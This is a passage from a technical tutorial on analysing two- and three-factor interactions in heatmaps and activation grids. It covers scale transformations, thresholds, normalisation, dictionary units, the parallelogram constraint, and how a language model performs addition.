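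A related test adds one term to the additive model. Berrington de González and Cox suggest a product of the two estimated effects, which for a grid means

y(a, b) = m + r(a) + c(b) + k r(a) c(b)

In an additive grid k is 0, and in an exactly multiplicative one k is 1/m, because the right-hand side then equals (m + r(a))(m + c(b))/m. In the worked grid, k = 1/6 reproduces every residual, such as 3 × 2/6 = 1 in the corner for 8 g over one day. Since m is 4, k is less than the 1/4 needed for an exactly multiplicative grid. Adding 2 to every reading would raise m to 6 and make the grid exactly multiplicative, so whether a grid is multiplicative depends on the scale used.

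### Drawing the interaction

In a heatmap of the nine raw readings, the brightest square is the reading of 10 for 8 g over one day. The additive prediction is also highest for that cell, at 9, so the square's brightness alone is not evidence of an interaction.

A residual heatmap shows what remains after the main effects are removed. It needs a diverging colour scale with white at zero and, for example, red for positive residuals and blue for negative ones. For the worked grid, the middle row and column are white, two opposite corners are red and the other two are blue. The scale should extend equally far from zero in both directions. If residuals run from −1 to 3 and the software puts white at the midpoint, 1, the cells with no interaction will look blue.

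Line plots show both the raw readings and the interaction. With duration along the horizontal axis and one line for each dose, the 1 g line falls by 2 from one day to four, the 4 g line by 4 and the 8 g line by 6. In an additive grid the lines would be parallel, with the same vertical gap at every duration, however the horizontal axis was stretched. *Interaction Plots* (2025), a manual page for the statistics package JMP, treats nonparallel lines as visual evidence of a possible interaction and advises checking its p-value before concluding that it exists. It is best to show both the line plot and the residual heatmap, because the heatmap alone does not show how large the main effects are. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) also uses both types of plot, with line plots for main effects and heatmaps for pairwise interactions.

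The rainbow colour map, a common choice, can distort a heatmap of either kind. It runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and its lightest colour, yellow, lies a little above the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 10, readings of 6 or 7 would stand out more than a 10, which would be dark red. The rapid changes of hue also look like boundaries where the readings change smoothly. A scale that goes steadily from dark to light avoids both problems for raw readings.

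Normalising each row separately can remove an interaction or introduce one. Rescaling every row of the worked grid to run from 0 to 1 turns all three rows into 1, 0.5, 0, which removes both the interaction and the effect of dose. Dividing each row by its largest value can introduce an interaction into additive data. The additive rows 3, 2, 1 and 6, 5, 4 become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 1, 0.83, 0.67, which are no longer parallel.

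Smoothing weakens interactions more than main effects. Replacing each cell of the worked grid with the average of itself and its neighbours, including diagonal ones, halves the main effects but shrinks the corner residuals from 1 to 0.25, and the interaction's share drops from 4.9% to 1.3%. Interpolation preserves the measured values but adds colours for doses and durations that nobody ran. A heatmap of plain squares with the numbers printed inside avoids these problems.

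Most software fits the colour range to each panel of a figure separately, so residuals of ±0.01 in one layer look as vivid as residuals of ±1 in another. Panels meant to be compared need the same range.

### From single readings to whole activation vectors

The same arithmetic works when each cell holds an activation vector instead of a single reading. The grand mean and the effects become vectors, and squared vector lengths replace squared numbers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) used an early version of this method to split each activation into a global mean, parts for the position in the text and for the context, and a residual.

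Projecting the interaction vectors onto a probe gives the residual heatmap of that probe's readings, because projection and averaging are both linear. A blank residual heatmap therefore means only that the interaction has no component along that probe, and it may be large in other directions. This equality fails for cosines and for units with a threshold, because they are not linear.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used a 2 × 2 grid of vectors to find out what "correctness" probes detect. Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers may detect the model's opinion instead. Lu had four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked each whether it believed its own answer. Lu kept only the confident judgements and averaged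 the activations at the end of the answer, before the model had seen the second question. This gave four mean vectors:

| | Model judges it correct | Model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

The usual contrast, A − D, changes both factors at once. Lu separated it into two main effects:

self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

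These add up to A − D. Each averages over both levels of the other factor, so the interaction, A − B − C + D, cancels out.

Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the other, using only answers of types B and C, where correctness and self-judgement conflict. The self-judgement direction tended to rank answers the model judged correct above those it judged wrong, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93 across eight comparisons. The correctness direction scored only 0.17 to 0.44 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, always worse than chance.

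This is good evidence that the part of these probes that transfers between subjects follows the model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of correctness. The correctness direction may point partly along the self-judgement direction. If it does, then in the conflict cases, where the model rejected every correct answer, the rejection can lower an answer's score by more than its correctness raises it.

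In other grids, the interaction is too large to leave out. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave three small models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and varied the two colours independently. With the colours coded as a = ±1 and b = ±1, each activation vector is

h = μ + aA + bB + abI

The product ab is 1 if the colours match and −1 if they differ, so the interaction vector I separates matching pairs from mismatched ones. Its share of the total squared length, |I|² / (|A|² + |B|² + |I|²), rose from 9–22% in early layers to 49–82% in middle layers. In a comparison task that varied grammatical number, the share stayed below 10% at every layer tested.

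The effect of changing Lina's colour is 2(A + I) for one of Niko's colours and 2(A − I) for the other. In the middle layer of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, these two vectors had an average cosine of −0.82, so the same edit pushed the activation in nearly opposite directions depending on Niko's colour. The main effect of Lina's colour is the average of the two vectors, so it would not have described the edit's effect in either case.

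*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation to three factors. In each prompt, an event runs between two months, A and B, and the model has to supply the month that is separated from a third month, C, by the same length of time. With 12 months in each slot, there are 1,728 combinations. The interaction of A and B is what remains after averaging over C and subtracting the mean and the main effects of A and B. The three-way interaction is what remains of the unaveraged values after subtracting the mean, the three main effects and the three two-way interactions.

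In Llama 3.1 8B, the interaction of A and B was organised by the number of months between them, and its share of the variation peaked at layer 15. The three-way interaction grew sharply around layers 17 and 18, where it became organised by the answer. We would expect this order if the model first works out the interval and then adds it to C. But the interactions of B with C and of C with A were also organised by their differences, which the task doesn't require. In control experiments, Arora and colleagues found that having two months in the same prompt can be enough to produce such a pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of a calculation.

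Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the two-factor version to ordinary text in *Everyone Was Right*. They asked whether a model represents "walk" as a verb by adding a component for "walk" to a component for verbs, or whether the combination also has a component of its own. They used 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, with each word occurring at least ten times in each class. They averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in a class to get one vector per cell.

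Noise makes squared lengths too large, which would inflate the interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each component in both, and replaced the squared length with the dot product of the two estimates. Errors that are independent between the halves then cancel on average. The shares below are for the final layers of six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

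| | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 5–10% | 10–25% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 4–8% | 5–9% |

The interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variation between cell averages before the first layer, where the model has not yet used any context. By the last layer, it accounted for more of that variation than the class effect did for nouns and verbs. However, as a share of all variation between occurrences, including variation due to the rest of the sentence, the interaction was only 2% to 8%.

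After removing the class direction that all the words share, Houghton and colleagues could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the largest models. Some difference should remain, because with two classes the interaction for "walk" is by definition the amount by which its own noun–verb difference departs from the average one. The result confirms that these word-specific differences are consistent enough to detect in single occurrences.

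They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled the size of the interaction. In some of these languages, word and class contributed additively to the next-token scores, so there was no interaction. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer often developed one anyway. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but the confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot produce an interaction from additive inputs, so the nonlinear layer must have created it.

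## Can the way a response is measured create an interaction?

A network can add the effects of two factors and still produce a grid that shows an interaction, because the measured response may be a nonlinear function of the quantity the factors affect. Psychologists face the same problem when they study memory or attention, since they can observe only something like the percentage of words a person recalls. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that such a measure is interesting only insofar as it reflects the underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related before drawing conclusions. If the relation is curved, two additive effects on memory can appear as an interaction in the percentage.

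### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. The 3 × 3 grid of dose and duration, where the interaction made up about 5% of the variation, is an example. Suppose a researcher replaces each danger reading with a new value:

| Old reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
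|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reading | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Higher readings stay higher, so the map preserves order. The grid becomes:

| | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 g | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 g | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Every row now falls by 1 and then by 2, so the grid is exactly additive and the interaction has gone.

A smoother map also works. Since adding 2 to every old reading makes the grid exactly multiplicative, log(y + 2) makes it additive. Adding 1 instead of 2 overcorrects, as the four corner cells show:

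| Scale | Difference of differences |
|---|---|
| y | 10 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 4 |
| log(y + 2) | log 12 − log 4 − log 6 + log 2 = 0 |
| log(y + 1) | log 11 − log 3 − log 5 + log 1 = −0.31 |

Depending on the scale, a large dose and a short duration reinforce each other, act separately or weaken each other.

In a 2 × 2 grid, an interaction smaller in magnitude than both main effects can be removed without changing the order of the readings. Let I be the interaction, measured as the difference of differences, and let A be the main effect of the first factor, measured as the sum of its effects at the two levels of the second. Those two effects are (A + I)/2 and (A − I)/2, which have the same sign only if I is smaller than A in magnitude. The same holds for the second factor. If I is smaller than both main effects, neither factor changes direction, and the highest and lowest readings lie in opposite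 corners. Moving the highest reading up or down can then bring I to zero without changing the order. In the corner cells, the main effects are 12 and 8 and the interaction is 4. Lowering the 10 to 6 removes the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) makes the general point in its subtitle, that the smallest effect in a 2 × 2 analysis of variance is always uninterpretable.

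Knowing that an interaction is removable doesn't tell us how the network computed its response. In the original grid, 1 g in one day and 4 g over four days both amount to 1 g a day, and both give a reading of 2. The two prompts at 2 g a day both give 4, and the two at 4 g a day give 6 and 7, so the invented probe's reading roughly follows the daily dose. We can't tell from the grid whether the network divides the total dose by the number of days or adds one term for dose to another for duration and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The second method can also track the daily dose because log(dose/days) = log(dose) − log(days).

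Overfitting can also easily remove an interaction. The map above has seven new values, two of which only set the zero and the unit of the scale. Adjusting the other five can remove an interaction with four degrees of freedom, so it is not surprising that the map removes this one. Birnbaum (1982) questioned a procedure that fits a map of this kind separately to each repetition of an experiment, then tests the interaction without accounting for the values it estimated. For a language model, it would be fairer to fit the map on half of the paraphrases and compute the interaction on the other half.

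Berrington de González and Cox add that the scale of a response should be interpretable. Taking the cube root of the response might make a grid additive, but it would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the response was a volume.

### Interactions that survive every change of scale

No order-preserving change of scale can remove a crossover interaction, in which the effect of one factor changes direction with the level of the other. Suppose a danger probe is applied to a template that varies insulin dose and the patient's blood sugar. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a larger dose should raise the reading when blood sugar is low and lower it when blood sugar is dangerously high. These effects keep their opposite directions under any order-preserving change of scale, so the grid cannot become additive, because additivity requires a given change of dose to have the same effect at every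 level of blood sugar.

Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a large British study of women's health. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not. Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk of non-users. A table that compares every cell with a single baseline tends to hide such a reversal, or crossover, so it helps to compute the effect separately at each level of the other factor. Berrington de González and Cox consider crossovers relatively rare and warn that a researcher who counted only crossovers as interactions would miss important ones.

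Larger grids can contain interactions that no change of scale removes even though neither factor changes direction. Luce and Tukey (1964), in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement*, gave a condition called double cancellation that detects some of them. In this invented grid, the readings rise along every row and down every column:

| | 4 days | 2 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 g | 1 | 5 | 7 |
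| 8 g | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose some change of scale made the readings additive. The reading for 1 g over two days is higher than for 4 g over four days (2 against 1), so shortening the time from four days to two must add more than raising the dose from 1 g to 4 g. The reading for 4 g in one day is higher than for 8 g over two days (7 against 6), so shortening the time from two days to one must add more than raising the dose from 4 g to 8 g. Together, these mean that shortening the time from four days to one must add more than raising the dose from 1 g to 8 g. Then 1 g in one day should give a higher reading than 8 g over four days, but it gives a lower one (3 against 4), so no change of scale can make the readings additive.

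Testing the condition requires at least three levels of each factor. Passing the test does not prove that an interaction is removable, because bigger grids must also satisfy longer conditions of the same kind. Linear programming can check directly whether any set of row and column terms reproduces the observed order.

All these tests rely on order, so noise that changes the order can make their results wrong. Each comparison in the example depends on a difference of 1, so an error of that size could create or hide the violation. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) builds on Loftus's distinction and develops a test for removable interactions.

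A second experiment can sometimes show whether an interaction comes from the response scale. Birnbaum (1974) asked people to rate how likeable a person described by two adjectives would be. The ratings contained interactions that a change of scale could remove, so the interactions might have come from uneven use of the rating scale. But when people rated the difference in likeableness between two adjectives, a simple subtraction model fitted, which suggested that they were using the scale evenly. Birnbaum then asked for differences between pairs of people, each described by two adjectives. The order of these judgements was inconsistent with any additive model, and Birnbaum concluded that the interactions were real.

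Researchers who study networks have an advantage over psychologists, because they can often read a quantity just before the step that bends it.

### How a threshold makes a conjunction

A unit's preactivation is the weighted sum it computes before applying its nonlinear function. Suppose the preactivation is −3 + 2a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and the unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

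| a, b | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preactivation | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a unit's preactivation is −3 plus 2 for each factor present. The factors do not interact in the preactivation, because each adds 2 whether or not the other is present. After the ReLU, the output is 1 when both factors are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. If the constant were +1 instead of −3, all four preactivations would be positive and the ReLU would change nothing.

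No strictly order-preserving map makes 0, 0, 0, 1 additive, because the three zeros have to stay equal. The grid therefore looks like a non-removable interaction even though the preactivation is exactly additive. This happens because the ReLU maps different preactivations to the same value. But the ReLU can only flatten an effect, not reverse it, so a response that rises with dose in one row and falls in another is good evidence that the preactivation was not additive, while a response to dose in only one row is not good evidence of this.

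### The parallelogram constraint

The same reasoning shows that a thresholded unit is limited in which cells of a grid it can respond to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit for the units of a transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each unit has a JumpReLU, which outputs the preactivation if it exceeds the unit's threshold and zero otherwise.

Suppose the preactivation p(x, y) is additive in the levels x and y of two factors. Its difference of differences is then zero, so for any other levels z and w,

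p(x, y) + p(z, w) = p(x, w) + p(z, y)

If the unit is active on (x, y) and (z, w), both preactivations on the left exceed the threshold θ, so their sum exceeds 2θ. The two on the right have the same sum, so at least one of them exceeds θ, and the unit must also be active on at least one of (x, w) and (z, y). The four cells are the corners of a rectangle in the grid. Ameisen and colleagues call this rule the parallelogram constraint.

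Their example is a unit meant to detect pairs of numbers that add up to 5. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. A model that adds correctly therefore needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing their sum.

The equation also requires the larger of the two preactivations on the right to be at least the average of the two on the left. If a JumpReLU unit reads 8 and 6 in two opposite corners, one of the other corners must read at least 7. Faint readings in both of the other corners would violate the equation, even if neither was zero.

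If a unit violates the constraint, its preactivation cannot be a sum of separate contributions from the two factors. Something earlier in the network must have combined them, though the grid does not show what. A unit that satisfies the constraint may still receive input from a unit that combines the factors.

The proof assumes that the preactivation is additive over the four prompts. Ameisen and colleagues obtain linear contributions by fixing the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the number the network divides by to normalise its activations. They fix both at their values on a single prompt, but every cell of a grid is a different prompt, so the attention pattern and the divisor can change from cell to cell. A violation may therefore come from a shift in attention rather than from an intermediate unit like those in the addition example.

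The proof also assumes a single threshold on a single sum. Neurons in Llama models and many other open models multiply two weighted sums, g and u, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. With a ReLU standing in for that function, one neuron can break the constraint:

| a, b | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| ReLU(g) × u | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

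Both g and u are additive in a and b, but the output is positive only when a and b match. Such a neuron can violate additivity even if no earlier layer combines a and b.

### Saturation and probabilities

A scale with a ceiling makes two additive effects appear to weaken each other, the opposite of what a ReLU does. Once one factor has pushed a reading near the top, the other can raise it only a little further.

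Probabilities have a lower limit of 0 as well as an upper limit of 1. The scale on which their effects add is often the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. In the table below, each of two factors adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer, and the cases differ only in their starting log-odds.

| Starting log-odds | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Interaction in probability |
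|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The effects are exactly additive in every row, but the interaction in probability is positive, zero or negative depending on how likely the answer was at the start. Two templates could easily give opposite results for this reason alone.

Language models compute a score called a logit for each possible next token, then use all the logits to calculate each token's probability. The log-probability of one token therefore depends on every other token's logit, and it can contain an interaction even if that token's own logit has none. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits avoids this, because it equals the difference between their log-probabilities, in which the term that depends on all the logits cancels.

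### Cosines and normalisation

Dividing by the length of the activation vector causes a worse problem than a curved scale does, because it can reverse the order of the readings. In a two-dimensional example, the probe is the direction (1, 0), the first factor always adds (1, 2) to the activation, and the second always adds (0, 5).

| | Activation | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
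| First factor only | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Second factor only | (1, 5) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Both factors | (2, 7) | 2 | 0.27 |

The first factor raises the projection by 1 whether or not the second is present. It lowers the cosine by 0.29 when the second factor is absent and raises it by 0.08 when the second is present. This crossover interaction comes entirely from using cosine as the measure. The second factor also seems to have a large effect on the cosine, although it adds nothing along the probe.

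Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and their length may change much less than in this example. This is easy to check by plotting the projection and the length as separate heatmaps. If the length is nearly constant across the grid, the cosine and the projection will have almost the same pattern.

### Competition and absorption in dictionaries

In some sparse dictionaries, a unit's activation depends on the other units. A TopK dictionary keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the cutoff varies with the text. Suppose a unit's preactivation is 3 at a small dose and 4 at a large one, in each of two contexts. The cutoff is 2 in three of the four combinations, but the large dose in the second context activates so many other units that the cutoff rises to 5. The unit's activation is then 3 and 4 in the first context but 3 and 0 in the second, so the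 effect of dose seems to change direction. A JumpReLU unit has its own fixed threshold, so it can't produce this reversal from an additive preactivation.

JumpReLU dictionaries are not necessarily more reliable in general. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted units that respond to one word and measured how far the word fell in the model's ranking of next tokens. When only the activation function differed, the word fell further with JumpReLU than with TopK, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.036). But when they compared two published families on 627 matched words, the words fell further with BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest activations across a batch of tokens, than with the JumpReLU family. The published families also differed in how their developers had trained them. Cho and colleagues did not run grids,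 so this is only indirect evidence about interactions, but it is a good reason to repeat a grid with a second dictionary. How a dictionary runs after training also matters. One family in the study was trained with TopK and then converted to fixed thresholds, so whether a unit is active no longer depends on how strongly other units respond.

Feature absorption, in which a specific unit activates in place of a general one, can leave a low reading in the grid where a high one would be expected, whatever the activation function. The readings below are invented for a general unit for medical risk and a specific unit for overdoses in children.

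| | General unit | Specific unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small dose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adult, large dose | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Child, small dose | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Child, large dose | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The general unit has an interaction of −3, with a crossover, and the specific unit has one of +3. If both units contribute equally to the representation of danger, the interactions cancel and the sum is additive. To guard against mistaking a gap in one unit's response for an interaction in the model, researchers can read the original activations with a probe or sum related units, weighting each by its contribution to the direction of interest.

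In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed the context, formatting or wording of prompts while keeping the request the same. They trained linear classifiers to judge the safety of prompts from the dictionary activations of two models, then selected up to 20 units per case that changed most consistently. These units accounted for 43% of the total contribution to changes in the classifier's score in Gemma 3 4B and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B, counting positive and negative contributions alike. A sum over even 20 well-chosen units can therefore miss about half of a change, and a heatmap of a single unit may miss most of it.

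Mei and Ma also found that, in all 27 dictionaries they tested, added context and formatting changed the activations more consistently than small edits to punctuation or words did. A researcher who introduces the second factor by adding a whole sentence is therefore more likely to switch units on and off for reasons unrelated to that factor.

### When the measured scale is the right one

When the response is a neuron's activation, there is no need to look for another scale, because the activation is the number that later layers receive. If it is 0, 0, 0, 1 across the four combinations of two factors, later layers receive a conjunction, even though the preactivation was additive. The neuron has computed that conjunction, since its threshold is part of the model.

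A sparse autoencoder's threshold is part of the researcher's tool. The model never computes the unit's activation, so a conjunction created by that threshold may not exist anywhere in the model. A transcoder is an intermediate case because its thresholds stand in for the nonlinear layer it imperfectly imitates. Whether an interaction measured with a probe belongs to the model depends on whether any later component uses the probe's direction. Since transformers normalise their activations before each layer, a cosine may sometimes be closer than a projection to what a later layer receives.

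Whether an interaction matters also depends on how a later component uses the number. If the component multiplies the number by a fixed weight and adds the result to a score, as the classifiers of Mei and Ma do, the interaction carries over to the score in proportion to the weight, so the measured scale is the right one for predicting the score. But if the component's output depends only on whether the number exceeds a threshold, only the order of the readings matters. In the original 3 × 3 grid, a threshold of 5 selects the readings of 6, 7 and 10. In the rescaled grid, a threshold of 5.5 selects the same three cells, so the removable interaction makes no difference to that component.

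The choice of scale can depend on how the measurement will be used. In the study of asbestos and smoking discussed by Berrington de González and Cox, the researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That decision depended on the number of additional cancer cases, so the additive scale was appropriate. The data showed no clear interaction on that scale, which suggested that a special programme was unnecessary. Similarly, probabilities are the appropriate scale for measuring how often a model will give a harmful answer, while logits are probably better for studying how the model combines two cues.

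Often nobody knows the right scale, because the relevant internal quantity cannot be measured. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, studied a language model called Jev as a judge of news summaries. They told it to give more or less weight than usual to properties such as length or formality. They tested all 15 pairs of six properties, using the four combinations of "more" and "less" for each pair, on 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. For each summary, they calculated the interaction as the difference of differences between the four scores, divided by 4, and the main effects in the same units. The root-mean-square interaction was 0.30 times the root-mean-square main effect when the instructions said "slightly more" or "slightly less", and 0.34 times when they said "more" or "less". Like Houghton and colleagues, they multiplied separate estimates to keep noise from inflating these figures.

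The instructions therefore did not combine additively, for at least two possible reasons. Both assume that the model gives each property an internal weight and computes the score from those weights. Two instructions might change the weights differently when given together than when given separately, for example if extra attention to length left less for formality. Alternatively, each instruction might change the weights by its usual amount, but the score might depend on them nonlinearly. The upper limit of Jev's five-level scale could cause this nonlinearity by itself. Yamamoto and Kuroki write that their measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

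They also found that, with the standard wording, an instruction's main effect within a pair was only 0.63 times its effect when given alone, measured along its usual pattern of score changes. Competition between the instructions could explain this, but saturation would also shrink the effects. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how much weight the model gives each property before it computes the score. Yamamoto and Kuroki used Jev through an interface that returned score probabilities but no activations. With an open model, a researcher could try to build a probe for the weight given to each property and check whether the interaction is already present at that stage.

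## What do stripes, grids and blocks in a heatmap say about the computation?

Addition is good for learning to read heatmaps because both factors are whole numbers, so a researcher can test every pair in a range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. They recorded each transcoder unit's activation at the equals sign, the last token before the answer. They then drew the activations as a 100 × 100 heatmap, which they call an operand plot, with one operand on each axis. Each plot shows the unit's response to every one of these prompts.

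### Patterns in an operand plot

Suppose a runs down the side of the plot and b runs along the bottom. These are the common patterns:

| Pattern | What the unit responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical stripe | The size of one operand | b is near 57 |
| Parallel stripes 10 cells apart | The last digit of one operand | b ends in 9 |
| Lattice of dots 10 cells apart | The last digits of both operands | a ends in 6 and b in 9 |
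| Isolated block | Ranges of both operands | a is near 36 and b near 60 |
| Single narrow diagonal | The exact sum | The sum is 95 |
| Diagonals 10 cells apart | The last digit of the sum | The sum ends in 5 |
| Broad diagonal band | The approximate size of the sum | The sum is near 92 |

Along each diagonal, b falls by as much as a rises, so the sum a + b stays constant. The width of a stripe or band shows how precisely the unit measures a quantity, and the spacing shows whether that quantity is a last digit.

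Stripes contain no interaction, since only one operand matters. The other patterns all contain one, but its size barely distinguishes them. If a unit has an activation of 1 wherever a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and 0 elsewhere, its heatmap shows a lattice, and the interaction accounts for 82% of the variation. If a unit responds whenever the sum ends in 5, its heatmap shows diagonals, and the interaction accounts for 100% because every row and column has the same average. The shares are similar even though a network needs more steps to produce the diagonals than the lattice.

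### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced the units that contribute to the answer for 36 + 59 and sorted them by role. "Add" units respond to one operand, "lookup table" units to a combination of the two, and "sum" units to the total. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the paths through these units, using an underscore to stand for any digit.

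| Role | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Add _9 | Add something near 57 |
| Lookup table | _6 + _9 | Near 36 + near 60 |
| Sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The labels are rough descriptions of where each unit responds, so the sizes don't have to add up exactly. The last step works because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Another path of moderate precision helps narrow down the size. Suppressing groups of units had effects largely consistent with this account.

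This differs from the method taught in schools, which carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 over to the tens. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, but the traced units did not support that explanation.

The same route appears for other pairs of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues examined the direct connections between units that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense given the two units' operand plots, with add units feeding lookup-table units, which in turn fed sum units. Almost no unit represented the full answer until the last layers.

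### Which patterns need an earlier step

Under the parallelogram constraint from the previous section, a unit that applies a threshold to a sum of separate contributions can't be active in two opposite corners of a rectangle of cells and inactive in both of the others. Consider a unit for the sum 95 on these four prompts:

| | b = 55 | b = 59 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 36 | 91 | 95 |
| a = 40 | 95 | 99 |

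The unit should respond to 36 + 59 and 40 + 55 but not to 36 + 55 or 40 + 59. This pattern breaks the constraint, so some earlier step must have combined the operands. A "_6 + _9" unit doesn't need such a step, because it can add 1 if a ends in 6, add another 1 if b ends in 9, and respond when the total exceeds 1.5.

You can quickly check the constraint by eye by comparing the columns in which the unit is active in any two rows. One row's active columns must include all of the other's, because if each row had an active column that the other lacked, those four cells would break the constraint. A lattice or a block passes because every row is either empty or identical to the other active rows, while a diagonal fails because its active columns shift from row to row.

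A broad band usually fails too. If a unit responds to sums from 88 to 97, it responds to 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, but not to 36 + 36 = 72 or 59 + 59 = 118. A unit that responds to every sum above 92 passes, because any column active in one row is also active in every row with a larger a. One threshold can therefore separate large sums from small ones but can't pick out a range in the middle.

Two steps are enough to detect an exact sum. Let s = a + b, and suppose three units compute max(0, s − 94), max(0, s − 95) and max(0, s − 96). A later unit that adds the first and last and subtracts twice the middle one gives 1 when s is 95 and 0 for every other whole number. But this would need a very precise value of s. The lookup-table units let the model combine a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit instead.

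The order of the operands complicates the "_6 + _9" example. Lindsey and colleagues say that their unit responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 "or vice versa". If a unit responds to both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, the constraint requires it to respond to 36 + 36 or 59 + 59 too. A unit that responded to both orders but to neither of those other sums would need an earlier step, as the unit for 95 does, unless the model's attention or normalisation changed between the prompts. A dictionary could avoid the problem by having one unit for each order.

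### Waves in modular addition

Periodic heatmaps of addition first appeared in much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 112 + 1 gives 0. They found that the networks represent each number as an angle on a circle and add another number by rotating further. Because a full turn ends where it began, the networks need no separate step to wrap round.

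These networks contain waves because they use the sines and cosines of angles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention.

A two-dimensional Fourier transform finds such waves in a heatmap. It writes an n × n grid as a sum of waves of the form cos(2π(ja + kb)/n), each with its own size and shift. The whole numbers j and k set how fast each wave varies along the a and b axes. The transform is closely related to the analysis of variance. If k is 0, the wave varies only with a and belongs to the main effect of a. If j is 0, it belongs to the main effect of b. If neither is 0, it averages to zero along every row and column and belongs to the interaction. A response that depends only on the sum modulo n uses only waves with j =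 k. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) applied this transform to a trained network's attention weights, which also had the shape of a two-dimensional cosine.

The networks still have to get from waves in a and b to a wave in a + b. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the method that Nanda and colleagues found as a combination of Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. The identity that turns two separate angles into the angle of their sum is

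cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

The table shows it for numbers that wrap round to 0 after 3, so ω is a quarter turn. Each entry lists the values for b = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| a | cos × cos | sin × sin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |

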